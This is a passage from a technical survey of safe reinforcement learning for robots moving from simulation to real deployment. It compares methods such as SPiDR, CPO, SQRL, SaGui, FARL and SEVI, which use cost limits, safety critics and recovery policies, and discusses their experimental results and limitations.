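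It also requires the predictions to differ by some minimum amount in every situation. The variance v is then never zero, so a large enough κ makes κv exceed the other terms too. But the required size of κ depends on ε, which the engineer doesn't know. Tangri and Calliess object that the guarantee covers the training procedure and not the particular policy in its actual environment.

### Tests on hardware and in simulation

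In tests by As and colleagues, SPiDR met the limit on the race car and the Go1, where plain domain randomisation broke it. The car had to reach a goal without leaving its arena or hitting any of three obstacles, and faster collisions incurred a higher cost. The Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn, and incurred a cost of 1 at every time step in which a joint came too close to the end of its range.

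SPiDR's caution did not noticeably worsen the robots' performance. SPiDR earned more reward than plain domain randomisation on the car, because the plain policies drove fast and often overshot the goal. On the Go1, the two methods lost a similar amount of reward between simulation and reality. When As and colleagues repeated the Go1 test with a different learning algorithm, again only SPiDR met the limit on the real robot.

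RAMU followed the commands in only 12 ± 4.8% of its Go1 trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial without falling. The comparison puts RAMU at a disadvantage, because it trained in a single simulator with its default settings. As and colleagues suggest that RAMU might transfer better if combined with domain randomisation, but they did not try this.

Five or ten trials per policy are not much evidence for a method intended for situations where even one accident is unacceptable. A policy that falls in one trial out of ten would still complete ten in a row without a fall about 35% of the time.

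The simulated tests covered six tasks and changed things that training had kept fixed. For one walking robot, training varied only motor strength, while the test also changed torso length. SPiDR met the limit on all six tasks, while plain domain randomisation and training in a single simulator met it on none. This is consistent with Queeney and Benosman's finding that randomising the wrong quantity brings little benefit. RAMU performed about as well as SPiDR on the four tasks from the benchmark that RAMU's inventors had used, but only SPiDR met the limit on the race car task with the missing tyre forces.

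As and colleagues also varied n, the number of simulators making predictions, from 1 to 128 on three of the tasks. A single prediction has no variance, so at n = 1 SPiDR is the same as plain domain randomisation. With eight or more simulators, the policies stayed within the limit on all three tasks, and adding more had little effect on reward. With up to 32, training took only slightly longer than without the penalty.

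### When all the simulators are wrong

Disagreement among the simulators doesn't reveal errors they all share. If none of them includes people, they will all predict that the robot can drive straight down an aisle, and the penalty will be as low when someone is standing there as when the aisle is empty.

Large shared errors do occur. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared a driving simulator with a real vehicle. The simulator gave between 3.5 and 11 times the real peak sideways acceleration, but only about a tenth of the real peak roll. The researchers found the fault only by comparing the simulated and real data. Several copies of that simulator with slightly different friction could easily have agreed with one another despite this fault.

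As and colleagues reply that engineers choose the ranges using their knowledge of the real machine, and that current simulators have supported zero-shot transfer on several robots. The simulated race car is better evidence, because SPiDR met the limit there even though every training simulator left out tyre forces. A plausible explanation is that fast driving, when the missing forces matter most, is also hard to predict in any model, so the simulators' predictions differ. Such differences would not help with people, who can step into an aisle where the simulators' predictions all match.

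### Choosing the penalty weight

The engineer also has to choose κ, and the right value varies greatly between tasks. On a simulated pole-balancing task, a κ of 0.6 kept the policy within the limit for every range of motor strengths that As and colleagues tried, but reduced its reward. They used a κ of 45 on the race car.

As and colleagues recommend starting with weights that make a typical penalty about as large as the cost of one unsafe step. The engineer tries the policy with the largest weight on the real machine, then moves to smaller weights until the measured cost is close to the limit. They argue that a large enough initial weight makes the first deployment safe and that the later trials only improve performance. This is their answer to the objection that real trials seem to defeat the purpose of zero-shot transfer.

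The answer is reasonable for the first deployment, but it depends on the engineer's judgement of what weight is large enough. The later trials also carry risk, because each smaller weight produces a new, less cautious policy, and the engineer learns whether it breaks the limit by running it. Where an accident would be intolerable, the engineer should keep the first weight that works and accept the lower reward.

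### The price of caution

A penalty leaves fewer policies within the limit. The robot may avoid a safe and useful shortcut only because the simulators' predictions about it differ. The variance also includes ordinary chance. If every simulator correctly gives a box an even chance of tipping left or right, their predictions will differ, and the penalty will apply although none is wrong. If the penalty is large enough, there may be no policy that meets the limit. In that case, As and colleagues say, the engineer must improve the simulator or let the robot learn safely on the real system.

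The SPiDR paper defends its method by comparing it with a simpler one, training to a stricter safety limit, which makes the agent equally cautious everywhere. For the real race car, the paper tested limits of 7.5 and 0 in simulation. Stricter limits reduced the cost measured on the real car, but not by enough, and with a limit of 0 the algorithm failed to find a policy that complied. SPiDR concentrated the agent's caution on situations that were hard to predict with the simulators.

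Even so, a frozen policy cannot correct mistakes that only real experience reveals. In *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, a race car trained in simulation overshot its goal because the simulator modelled drifting badly. After 20 trials of further learning on the real car, it reached the goal faster and more precisely. An engineer who rules out learning after deployment gives up this improvement, though it is one of performance rather than safety.

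## The case for continuing to train under the same limit

Knight and Achiam argued in 2020 that engineers should fine-tune the policy in the deployment environment, because zero-shot transfer was unlikely to handle everything new there.

Their plan sets two conditions. First, training should bring the robot as close as possible to meeting the limit before it enters the warehouse, though it may still exceed the limit when it arrives. Second, once the robot meets the limit, it should stay within it throughout further training.

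### Walls in training, poles and people in deployment

Knight and Achiam tested the plan in simulation. A robot must travel the length of a cluttered hallway, earning reward for moving forward and incurring a cost for touching an obstacle. In training, the obstacles are walls whose positions change slightly at random so that the robot can't memorise them. In deployment, they are either poles or simulated people who move according to recordings of human motion.

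The two robots are Point, which controls its speed and heading directly, and Doggo, which has four legs and has to learn to walk. Both see the hallway through a 50-by-50-pixel depth camera. The camera shows only part of the surroundings, so the policy network has a memory of earlier observations from the episode.

Knight and Achiam used soft actor-critic, a learning algorithm that rewards the agent for varying its actions as well as for completing its task, so that it keeps exploring. They added a cost critic and a Lagrange multiplier, and used the same algorithm in both environments. They allowed 0.01 unsafe events per step, or about 10 in a full episode of 1,000 steps.

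The table compares robots trained from scratch in the deployment environment with robots that had trained only among walls and not yet in deployment.

| Robot and obstacles | Reward, from scratch | Cost, from scratch | Reward, transferred | Cost, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, poles | 1,090 | 0.4 | 756 | 1,000 |
| Point, people | 1,040 | 16 | 935 | 5.5 |
| Doggo, poles | 800 | 1.8 | 877 | 3.1 |
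| Doggo, people | 965 | 2.2 | 946 | 3.9 |

These results give mixed support to the premise that zero-shot transfer is unlikely to work. In three of the four cases, the transferred robot met the limit without further learning. Among people, Point was safer than the robot trained from scratch, which exceeded the limit. Knight and Achiam wrote that they were surprised by how well the policies transferred.

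The fourth case was a complete failure, with a cost of 1,000, or about one unsafe event per step of the episode. Knight and Achiam had warned that a robot that had never seen a round object could get stuck between poles. The failure involved the simpler robot and stationary obstacles, which an engineer might well have expected to be the easiest case.

The low costs among people are also partly due to how Knight and Achiam counted them. Because the simulated people could fall on the robot, it incurred a cost only the first time it touched each person. A robot that leaned against one person for a whole episode would incur a cost of 1, while one that leaned against a pole could incur up to 1,000.

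### What fine-tuning added

Knight and Achiam then fine-tuned Doggo in both deployment environments. The transferred Doggo had a much lower total cost during fine-tuning than a Doggo trained there from scratch, and it ended with a similar reward. This supports training somewhere harmless first, but it is weaker evidence for fine-tuning, because Doggo already met the limit when it arrived. Point among the poles would have been the harder test, but they presented fine-tuning results only for Doggo. They attributed their success mostly to the similarity between the training and deployment environments, and left open how to ensure safety when these differ more. In other experiments, discussed later, pre-trained agents lost their safety or their skill when training resumed.

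The policy received its last reward and last cost as inputs, alongside the camera image. Doggo learned to adapt within an episode by stepping back whenever it incurred a cost. Without this feedback, a small error in estimating the danger could leave it leaning against a wall and repeatedly incurring the cost. Removing the feedback made Doggo much less safe. Knight and Achiam ran this comparison among the walls of the training environment, so it does not show how much stepping back helps with unfamiliar obstacles.

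*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends this idea by training a policy to adapt to new tasks using the history of its own actions and their results, without changing the network's weights. The policy also receives the total cost it may still incur in the episode, so it can become more careful as that amount shrinks.

### Checking the predicted cost of each update

The Lagrangian method that Knight and Achiam used cannot ensure that every policy during training meets the limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) had already proposed an algorithm for this stricter demand, CPO, which predicts a new policy's cost before adopting it.

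CPO first runs the current policy π_k for a batch of episodes. It then looks for the policy π with the highest predicted reward that satisfies two conditions:

J_C(π_k) + A_C(π)/(1−γ) ≤ d and D(π, π_k) ≤ δ

A_C(π) is the average amount by which π's choice of action raises expected future cost, compared with π_k's choice, in the situations that π_k visits. D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, and δ is a small number that the engineer chooses.

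Suppose γ is 0.99, the robot's current cost is 8 and the limit is 10. If a new policy's choices add 0.02 to expected future cost at an average step, its predicted cost is 8 + 100 × 0.02 = 10, so CPO may adopt it. But the prediction assumes the robot will encounter the same situations under the new policy as under the old one. A faster robot will enter corners at speeds it rarely reached under the old policy, and its choices there may be much worse than the average suggests. The second condition limits this error by keeping the new policy close to the old one.

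Achiam and colleagues proved how large the remaining error can be:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γε/(1−γ)²

ε is the largest change in expected future cost, up or down, that results in any state when the robot takes one action from the new policy and then returns to the old one.

The right-hand side is the limit plus a positive number, so a policy can satisfy the bound and still break the limit. That number is large at realistic settings. In the paper's experiments, γ was 0.995 and δ was 0.01, which makes the possible excess about 5,600 times ε. If ε is only 0.01 unsafe events, the cost can exceed a limit of 10 by 56. To reduce the excess to 1 at the same ε, the engineer would have to make δ about 3,000 times smaller, and the robot would learn very slowly.

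They also derived an update that would keep every policy within the limit if the first one is. It adds an allowance for the worst-case error to the predicted cost. With γ close to 1, the allowance is so large that the algorithm can take only tiny steps, so they left the allowance out of the practical version.

The practical version of CPO introduces further errors because it replaces the cost condition with a linear approximation and estimates every quantity from a limited number of episodes. To compensate, Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin to the cost, equal to the predicted probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps. This removed nearly all of the excess over the limit in their tests. Measurements from 2026, discussed later with the case for testing new policies, show that CPO still breaks limits in practice.

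The experiments with constrained policy optimization (CPO) used simulated robots that learned from scratch. One task rewarded a robot for running in a wide circle but required it to stay inside a narrower strip. CPO kept the cost close to the limit, while a Lagrangian method with the same restriction on step size often overshot it. A four-legged robot trained with the Lagrangian method roughly met the limit for about 350 updates, but then it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. The same could happen to a robot in the warehouse, so a long record of compliance during fine-tuning does not show that the next skill it learns will be safe.

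CPO suits a robot that is already within the limit when it arrives in the warehouse, as training beforehand is meant to ensure. If the robot starts so far above the limit that no nearby policy meets it, CPO ignores reward and updates the policy only to reduce unsafe events. The robot continues to cause too many of them until enough updates have brought it within the limit.

### Starting at low force

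A robot that starts above the limit could still do little harm if it moved gently. In *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, Held and colleagues (2017) applied this idea to a robot arm by limiting its torque, the turning force of its motors. They assumed the worst damage from an unsafe movement is proportional to the torque limit T. If the arm is in an unsafe position for a share p of time steps, its expected damage is at most p × T, in suitable units. They required this product to stay at or below a damage limit D.

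The arm starts with a torque limit below D, so it meets the damage limit even if every step is unsafe. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm updates the policy and sets a new torque limit:

T = D / (p + Δ₁ + Δ₂)

Δ₁ is the probability that the policy would have chosen a torque beyond the old limit, and it allows for the stronger movements that a higher limit would permit. Δ₂ allows for the change in the policy, on the assumption that every action the new policy takes differently could be unsafe. Suppose D is 0.5, the arm was unsafe in 10% of steps, Δ₁ is 0.05, and Δ₂ is 0.126, the value for one motor at the step size used in deployment. The new torque limit is then 0.5/(0.1 + 0.05 + 0.126), or about 1.8. Without the two allowances, it would be 0.5/0.1, or 5.

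In simulation, Held and colleagues tested the method on an arm that had to swirl a cup without tipping it. They made the arm's masses and damping 10 to 100 times smaller than in training. The full method kept expected damage below the limit D, but removing either allowance led to violations. When they varied D, the measured damage exceeded it in some trials with only five episodes per batch, but never with larger batches.

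They then tested a real PR2, a two-armed research robot, with a cup full of almonds. In five repetitions of about eight minutes of movement, it spilled an average of 7.8 almonds with their method and 18.2 with no torque limit. Because friction was much greater than in simulation, they had to start the torque limit at 1.8, above the damage limit, D, of 1.3. The arm's first movements therefore met the damage limit only if at most 72% of steps were unsafe. The measured damage stayed below D, but this was not guaranteed, as it would have been with a lower starting torque limit.

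The warehouse robot could start with a low speed limit in the same way. This would make early collisions less harmful but not necessarily rarer, and a cost function that counts every contact equally would not reflect the reduced harm.

### A new multiplier for a new job

The best multiplier λ varies with the job, so *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposes estimating a new λ before the robot learns a new job.

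The method stores the expected totals of each outcome under an old policy, called successor features, separately from how much those outcomes are worth. For example, an old policy might be expected to deliver 6 boxes to bay A and 3 to bay B, with 2 collisions. The policy's expected reward is 6 if the job is to supply bay A, and 3 if the job changes to bay B. The engineer can work this out without running the policy again.

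To estimate λ, the algorithm finds the old policy with the best combined score for reward and cost on the new job at the current λ. It then updates λ in the usual way and repeats. Using the resulting λ, the robot looks up, for each possible action, the best combined score any old policy would achieve after it, and takes the action with the highest score.

Feng and colleagues tested this on a grid of four rooms, a simulated arm and a simulated navigation robot. Their method generally had the fewest failures of the transfer methods they compared. In the four rooms, re-estimating λ led to fewer failures than fixing it at 0 or 1, even when they re-estimated it less often. They criticised Knight and Achiam's approach for having no efficient way to evaluate old policies on a new job, which makes it hard to use with many jobs.

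Their theory limits how far the robot's combined score can fall short of the best possible one, but this does not guarantee safety, because a robot can have a good combined score while breaking the cost limit. The method assumes that the dynamics stay the same, so a new λ would help with a new delivery bay but not with a slippery floor. Feng and colleagues accept that some failures are unavoidable while the robot explores.

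### Starting from recorded data

An engineer may have recordings of a real machine instead of a simulator. A policy trained on recordings avoids a simulator's errors, but it has little basis for choosing actions in situations that nobody recorded. Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *FOSP*, therefore trained a policy on recordings and then fine-tuned it. They found that resuming training directly often lowered performance and increased violations initially.

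FOSP keeps the old policy unchanged and trains a new one beside it. At each step both policies propose an action, and the algorithm chooses between them at random, favouring the action with the better balance of estimated reward and cost, so the old policy still acts some of the time while the new one learns. Another network estimates the probability that the current situation will lead to a violation. Training concentrates on reducing cost where this probability is high and on raising reward where it is low.

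The recordings for each simulated task came from 600 episodes, 200 each from a safe policy, an unsafe policy and a random policy. Both training and fine-tuning used a world model, a network that learns to predict the next camera image, reward and cost, so the policy could also practise on predictions. The table shows the average cost per episode after different amounts of fine-tuning.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | 20,000 steps | 100,000 steps | 500,000 steps |
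|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals | 1.5 | 3.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reach goals, more obstacles | 7.6 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reach goals, wheeled robot | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Press buttons | 9.6 | 8.6 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Push an object | 18.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

Fine-tuning reduced the cost on all five tasks, and reward rose as well. But on the first task, the cost more than doubled before it fell. With a limit of 2, that robot would have been safe at the start and end of fine-tuning but would have exceeded the limit in between. The recordings also came from the same tasks as the fine-tuning, so these results provide little evidence about a change of environment.

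Cao and colleagues tested a change of environment with a real robot arm that had to touch a target without hitting obstacles. They trained it on 200 recordings of a person steering the arm, 50 of which included a collision. They then fine-tuned it on new tasks, which had more obstacles, or obstacles or a target of a different shape. The arm hit an obstacle in 50–60% of attempts before fine-tuning, 40–45% during it and 20–30% afterwards. It reached the target in 20–40% of attempts before fine-tuning and 50–65% afterwards.

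This is good evidence that fine-tuning can make a transferred policy safer in a new setting. But the arm hit something in more than two out of five attempts while it was learning. Collisions that do no harm to a small plastic block could injure a person in a warehouse aisle.

A policy trained only on recordings of safe episodes became reckless, because its world model had no examples of safety violations and so predicted none, while a policy trained only on unsafe episodes became too cautious to do its job. An engineer using this method therefore needs recordings of accidents, or of harmless imitations of them. Fine-tuning also failed when the new environment looked completely different, because the robot no longer recognised the hazards.

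### Carrying over a sense of danger

The robot may be able to keep what it has learned about danger when its job changes. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, trained a separate network to estimate how soon an unsafe event might follow from a state. After each episode, the algorithm labels every state with the number of steps that passed before the next unsafe event. The network learns from these labels how likely an unsafe event is within each range of steps, up to a fixed horizon. The policy receives these probabilities as extra inputs. For example, the warehouse robot might learn that approaching a corner at full speed often leads to a collision within five steps.

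Their framework, SRPL, trains the network on data from many past policies so that the estimates depend less on the robot's current behavior. They expected this to make the estimates useful for other tasks.

In the first tests, which involved no transfer, adding the network to CPO reduced the number of pens dropped during training from 6,667 to 4,797 in a simulation where a robot hand turns a pen. On a navigation task, it raised average reward from 6.3 to 11.6 and reduced unsafe events from 1.61 to 1.49 per 100 steps, averaged over all of training. That average still exceeded the limit, which was equivalent to 1 event per 100 steps.

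Mani and colleagues tested transfer by moving the network from a task in which a robot presses buttons to one in which it drives to a goal. They gave both tasks inputs of the same size. With a new policy, the transferred network helped the robot meet the limit sooner, even when the network was frozen. Freezing it did limit the final result, because the hazards were distributed differently in the two tasks, but fine-tuning removed this disadvantage. When they also transferred the policy, fine-tuning the network gave faster learning and better compliance than transferring the policy alone.

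This gives some support to Ray and colleagues' conjecture that knowledge of costs carries over between tasks better than knowledge of rewards, though it comes from one pair of similar simulated tasks. The network also looks only a limited number of steps ahead. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long single-track road that leads to danger, where the robot cannot turn back once it has entered. The network would rate the entrance as safe because the danger is too many steps away.

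### Fine-tuning on real machines in 2026

Some of the newest methods use more than the cost limit to keep the robot safe while it learns. *SLowRL* (2026) took jumping and trotting policies trained in simulation and fine-tuned them on a real Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. It trained only a small set of added weights and used a separate recovery policy to enforce safety. Fine-tuning took 46.5% less time than with a standard algorithm and caused almost no safety violations. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) also uses a recovery policy, for robots that handle objects. If the predicted cost of the next few steps is above a threshold, the recovery policy's action replaces the learning policy's.

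## The case for a separate safe policy that protects the learner

Fine-tuning can undo the robot's safe habits because it changes the network weights that encode them. Supporters of a separate guard argue, much as Ray and colleagues conjectured, that knowledge of danger stays useful from one job to the next. To protect that knowledge, they would store it in a separate component that the reward for a new job cannot alter. This component steps in when the learner is about to do something unsafe.

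The simplest guard is a shield, which blocks actions the engineer has identified in advance as unsafe, such as driving too fast to stop before the next shelf. This requires some prior knowledge of the dynamics, since the stopping distance depends on the floor. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) add in *SafeExplorer* that a shield corrects a single action, whereas a recovery policy can keep control for many steps, which a robot that is losing its balance may need. Other guards use the training environment to learn what is dangerous, so the engineer doesn't have to specify it by hand.

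### A safety critic with a veto

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, proposed SQRL, which gives a network called a safety critic a veto over the learner's actions. The critic estimates the probability that an action will lead to a failure, such as a fall, and gives less weight to failures further in the future. It learns from the rule

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ_safe × (expected Q of the next state and action)

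where I(s) is 1 if the robot has failed in state s and 0 otherwise. In the default settings, γ_safe is 0.7 and the veto applies to estimates above 0.1. If an action makes a fall certain in six steps, its estimate is 0.7⁶, or about 0.12, and SQRL rejects it. If the fall is seven steps away, the estimate is about 0.08 and the action passes. The veto therefore works only against dangers a few steps ahead.

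In pre-training, the policy and the critic learn together on an easier version of the task, where failures do no harm. The critic learns from recent behaviour under the veto, because data from early attempts would make it overestimate the danger of cautious actions, which were often followed by reckless ones. The robot also tries actions whose estimated risk is just under the veto's threshold, which teaches the critic where safe behaviour ends.

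In deployment, SQRL samples several actions from the policy at each step, discards those whose estimated risk is above the threshold and picks one of the rest, favouring those with higher probability under the policy. If it has discarded them all, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. A Lagrange multiplier also penalises the policy for proposing risky actions, so fewer should need to be discarded over time.

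Srinivasan and colleagues tested this in three simulations and gave every competing method the same pre-training. In the first, an agent had to reach a goal beyond two lava pits, either by crossing a narrow bridge between them or by going the long way round. It fell into the lava in about 1% of attempts while learning. In the second, a four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second had to reach 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time during fine-tuning, and a policy without the critic fell about three times as often. In the third, a robot hand had to turn a cube 50% farther than in pre-training. SQRL dropped the cube least often, but the policy without a critic became better at turning it. A critic trained on an easier task can block movements that are necessary for a harder one.

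Srinivasan and colleagues also proved that every policy SQRL produces during fine-tuning keeps its probability of failure below the threshold. The proof assumes that the critic is accurate, that pre-training covered every situation the robot meets in deployment, and that a safe action always exists.

### A guide that takes over after the first cost

A veto doesn't help much if every action the policy proposes is bad. SaGui, the method of Yang and colleagues, keeps a complete second policy, the guide, ready to drive the robot out of trouble. It works in three steps:

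1. In the training environment, the guide learns to stay within the cost limit. It has no task reward and instead earns a small reward for the distance it moves at each step.
2. In deployment, a new policy called the student starts every episode. Unlike the guide, it can observe the goal. After the first unsafe event, the guide takes control until the episode ends.
3. The student learns from the experience that both policies collect, and it earns extra reward for acting as the guide would.

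The student's reward for action a in state s becomes

r + λ log π_guide(a | s)

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier and π_guide(a | s) is the probability that the guide would take the same action. Suppose that, when approaching a shelf, the guide brakes with probability 0.5 and accelerates with probability 0.05. If λ is 0.8 because the student is breaking the limit, accelerating earns the student 1.84 less than braking. Once the student complies and λ has fallen to 0.1, the difference is only 0.23, and the student can concentrate on its job.

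The guide often takes actions that the student would rarely take, and learning from them can destabilise the student's critics. SaGui therefore weights each of the guide's actions between 0.1 and 2, giving more weight to those the student would have been likely to take.

Yang and colleagues ran SaGui ten times on each of three simulated navigation tasks, with cost limits of 5, 8 and 25. On the easiest task, they also changed one part of the method at a time.

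| Change to SaGui | Result |
|---|---|
| Guide earns no reward for moving | Safe, but the student needs more experience |
| Weight on imitation is fixed or falls on a schedule | Equally safe, but the student learns more slowly |
| Guide collects all the experience | Safe during training, but the student doesn't learn a safe and optimal policy |
| Student collects all the experience | Breaks the limit early in training, then ends about as well |

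The last two rows support dividing the work between the guide and the student. The guide protects the robot while the student is still unsafe, but the student also has to act for itself to learn the task.

Among the methods Yang and colleagues compared, only SaGui and Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO) stayed within the safety limit throughout training on all three tasks. EGPO had an easier problem because its expert had already learned the actual task, whereas SaGui's guide had never observed a goal. Even so, only SaGui's student became safe enough to work on its own. Agents that learned from scratch, with the Lagrangian method or with CPO, exceeded the limit at first and never met it on the hardest task. Pre-training these agents did not solve the problem, as discussed later. A version of SaGui that passed control from guide to student on a fixed schedule also did not stay safe on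 the two harder tasks.

### A teacher that steps back

SaGui switches at any cost above zero, however small. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, adjusted this trigger for a simulated car that has to change lanes on a highway. Their cost rises as the gap to a nearby vehicle shrinks below 1.2 seconds of driving. When it exceeds a threshold τ, a teacher that learned on a simpler highway without the task reward takes over for the rest of the episode. After each round of training, the threshold changes by the rule

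new τ = old τ + 0.5 × (target rate − recent rate)

where both rates are the share of steps in which the teacher has control. If the target is 5% and the teacher recently drove for 3% of steps, τ rises by 0.01 and the student gets slightly more freedom. If the student becomes reckless and the teacher has to drive more often, τ falls again.

After training, the student crashed in 1.3% of test episodes on average across light, medium and dense traffic. A policy trained with a Lagrangian method and no teacher crashed in 5.3%. The student's crash rate was 75% lower, and it also drove 6.9% faster, but the other policy used nothing learned on the simpler highway. The student had a smaller advantage over two fairer baselines, a fine-tuned copy of the teacher, which crashed in 3.3% of episodes, and EGPO, which crashed in 2.7%.

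Huang and colleagues found that a teacher's intervention alone was not enough to make students safe. They removed the adjustable threshold, the reward for imitation and the extra weight on actions that suit the student, leaving only a teacher that intervened under a fixed setting. The students crashed in 34–39% of test episodes, far more often than the baseline without a teacher. The teacher crashed in only 1% of episodes in medium traffic, so the students had a safe example but did not learn enough from it.

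### A recovery policy on a real robot arm

*Failure-Aware RL*, from January 2026, tested a guard on a real Franka Emika Panda arm, where mistakes can do physical damage, unlike in a lane-changing simulator. A failure meant that a person had to intervene, for example to replace a broken object.

The method, FARL, first trains three components on recordings. A task policy learns from examples of the task, a recovery policy learns from examples of escaping near-failures, and a world model learns to predict costs from examples of both success and failure. In deployment, the recovery policy takes over whenever the world model predicts too high a cost over the next few steps. The task policy continues to learn, but the recovery policy and the world model stay frozen, partly because deployment provides too few failures to train the recovery policy on.

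The researchers first tested FARL on four simulated tasks, such as pushing an object past a fragile vase. During a million steps of fine-tuning, FARL had 43.6% fewer episodes with a failure than the same learning algorithm without a guard. It still failed in 879 to 3,393 episodes per task. Replacing the world model with a safety critic that uses SQRL's learning rule increased failures by 14–92%, with the largest increase in a task with a rolling ball. Replacing the recovery policy with a planner that searched for safe actions in the world model increased failures by 11–130%.

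They also fine-tuned the same starting policy with three constrained algorithms that have no separate guard. On one pushing task, FARL averaged a final reward of 4,594, compared with 421 for a Lagrangian method and 156 for CPO. The constrained algorithms had largely lost the ability to do the task, though they may have been safer, since the paper reports only rewards for this comparison.

The real arm had three tasks. It pushed an object, treated as fragile, to a target behind a wall. It pushed another object while a person moved a decorative flower into its way. It also kicked a ball towards a target on uneven turf, where the ball could easily roll out of bounds. For each task, a person spent 30 to 60 minutes steering the arm to record the examples, including deliberate failures. The arm then learned for 50 episodes, either with FARL or without a guard.

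FARL reduced failures by 73.1% on average. The table shows the average reward before and after learning.

| Task | No guard, before | No guard, after | FARL, before | FARL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile object and wall | 343 | 369 | 350 | 364 |
| Moving obstacle | 263 | 308 | 321 | 385 |
| Ball on turf | 513 | 616 | 579 | 639 |

The paper also reports an 11.3% improvement in performance, which is FARL's average gain over its own starting reward. By the same calculation, the arm without a guard improved by about 15%. This difference may not mean much, because the reward measurements are noisy. According to the *Failure-Aware RL* project page, both methods started from the same policy, yet on the second task that policy's measured reward was 263 in one case and 321 in the other. Failures dropped sharply with FARL, with no obvious loss of performance, but there is too much noise to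 tell which method learns the job better.

This is stronger evidence for guards than any simulation, but it does not test whether a guard still works after being moved to a new setting. The recorded failures came from the arm's own tasks and imitated the mistakes it was likely to make in them. A warehouse engineer with only a simulator would have to hope that the simulated failures resembled the real ones.

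### When the guard is wrong

A guard learns about danger in training, so it can be wrong in deployment for the same reasons as any other policy. For example, a critic that learned braking distances on a dry floor will allow speeds that are too high on a wet one. Yang and colleagues prove that a safe policy stays safe, but the proof covers their guide only if everything that affects cost works as it did in training. They accept that the guide may otherwise be useless.

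Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, measured how much accuracy safety critics lose when conditions change. They trained critics for three robot-arm tasks and then made changes such as adding unfamiliar objects or rearranging cables. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsafe runs that the critic flags and the share of safe runs that it lets pass. Guessing would score 0.5.

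| Task | SQRL-style critic, familiar | SQRL-style critic, changed | SEVI, familiar | SEVI, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a block from a stack (simulated) | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Fit a nut onto a peg (simulated) | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Insert a USB plug (real arm) | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

On the real arm, the SQRL-style critic was not much better than guessing after conditions changed, and on the nut task it was no better than guessing even before they changed.

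SEVI addresses this problem by estimating both the risk of an action and how much training data supports that estimate. It hands control to a recovery policy if the risk is too high or the support too weak. Shithil and Liu compared guards over three-hour sessions in which the real arm learned to insert the plug. Sessions averaged 56 unsafe events with no guard, 35 with the SQRL-style critic and 15 with SEVI. When SEVI used only the risk estimate, the average was 32, so most of its advantage over the SQRL-style critic came from also handing over control when too little data supported the estimate. The arm also learned the task better with SEVI, succeeding in 83% of final tests, compared with 68% with the SQRL-style critic.

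However, SEVI's critic still flagged only 57% of unsafe runs on the USB task after conditions changed, compared with 51% for the SQRL-style critic. Its higher score came mostly from raising fewer false alarms. A critic that misses 43% of unsafe runs cannot be the only protection for people in an aisle.

Another response is to stop the robot. The safety filter in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) halts the robot if the filter cannot keep its uncertainty below a threshold, which can happen when the camera image looks nothing like those in training. Stopping is a good last resort for a slow warehouse robot but a poor one for a car in fast traffic or a legged robot in mid-stride.

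An engineer can also look for the guard's mistakes before deployment. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2023) adds a laboratory stage between simulation and deployment. In the lab, a backup policy trained in simulation overrides risky actions while the robot learns in more realistic conditions. The method then uses a statistical bound to estimate how safe the trained robot will be in similar places it hasn't seen. Zubia and colleagues instead train the guide under disturbances, as discussed later.

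Even so, freezing the guard keeps the new reward from overwriting what the guard has learned, but it also prevents the guard from correcting its mistakes. If FARL's world model underestimates the danger of a certain push, it will continue to do so even after the arm repeatedly breaks objects. Letting the guard learn in deployment would fix this, but it would sacrifice some of the stability that was the reason for having a separate guard.

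### Reacting before the first accident

SaGui's guide takes over only after a cost has occurred. If the cost is a collision with a person, that is too late.

Yang and colleagues' design makes sense for a limit on average cost, which permits some unsafe events. They train the guide to keep expected future cost within the limit, and argue that it should roughly do so even if it takes over at the moment of an unsafe event. If the limit is 5, the student can cause one event without using it up. But a student that caused an event in every episode would break a limit of 0.5 however well the guide drove afterwards. The student may also hand over in situations that the guide never met in training, such as heading for a shelf at full speed, and the guide's past performance is little evidence of how it would cope with those.

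SQRL and FARL avoid the delay by acting on a prediction, but they depend on that prediction being right. A simpler remedy is to change what counts as a cost. If the robot incurs a cost for coming within half a metre of a person, the first cost is a warning, and the guide can take over before anyone is hurt. Huang and colleagues' cost works this way, because a short gap to the next car usually comes before a crash. The engineer must choose the distance carefully, since a guide that takes over at every near approach leaves the student little chance to learn to work around people.

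### States past rescue

Sometimes no policy can prevent an accident. A robot that enters a corner too fast will hit the shelf whether the student or the guide is steering. SQRL's proof excludes such cases by assuming that a safe action always exists, but on some machines these cases are common. Daneshmand and colleagues found that 8.7% of the recovery policy's interventions ended in a fall on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, compared with less than a fortieth of that rate on HalfCheetah, a simpler simulated runner.

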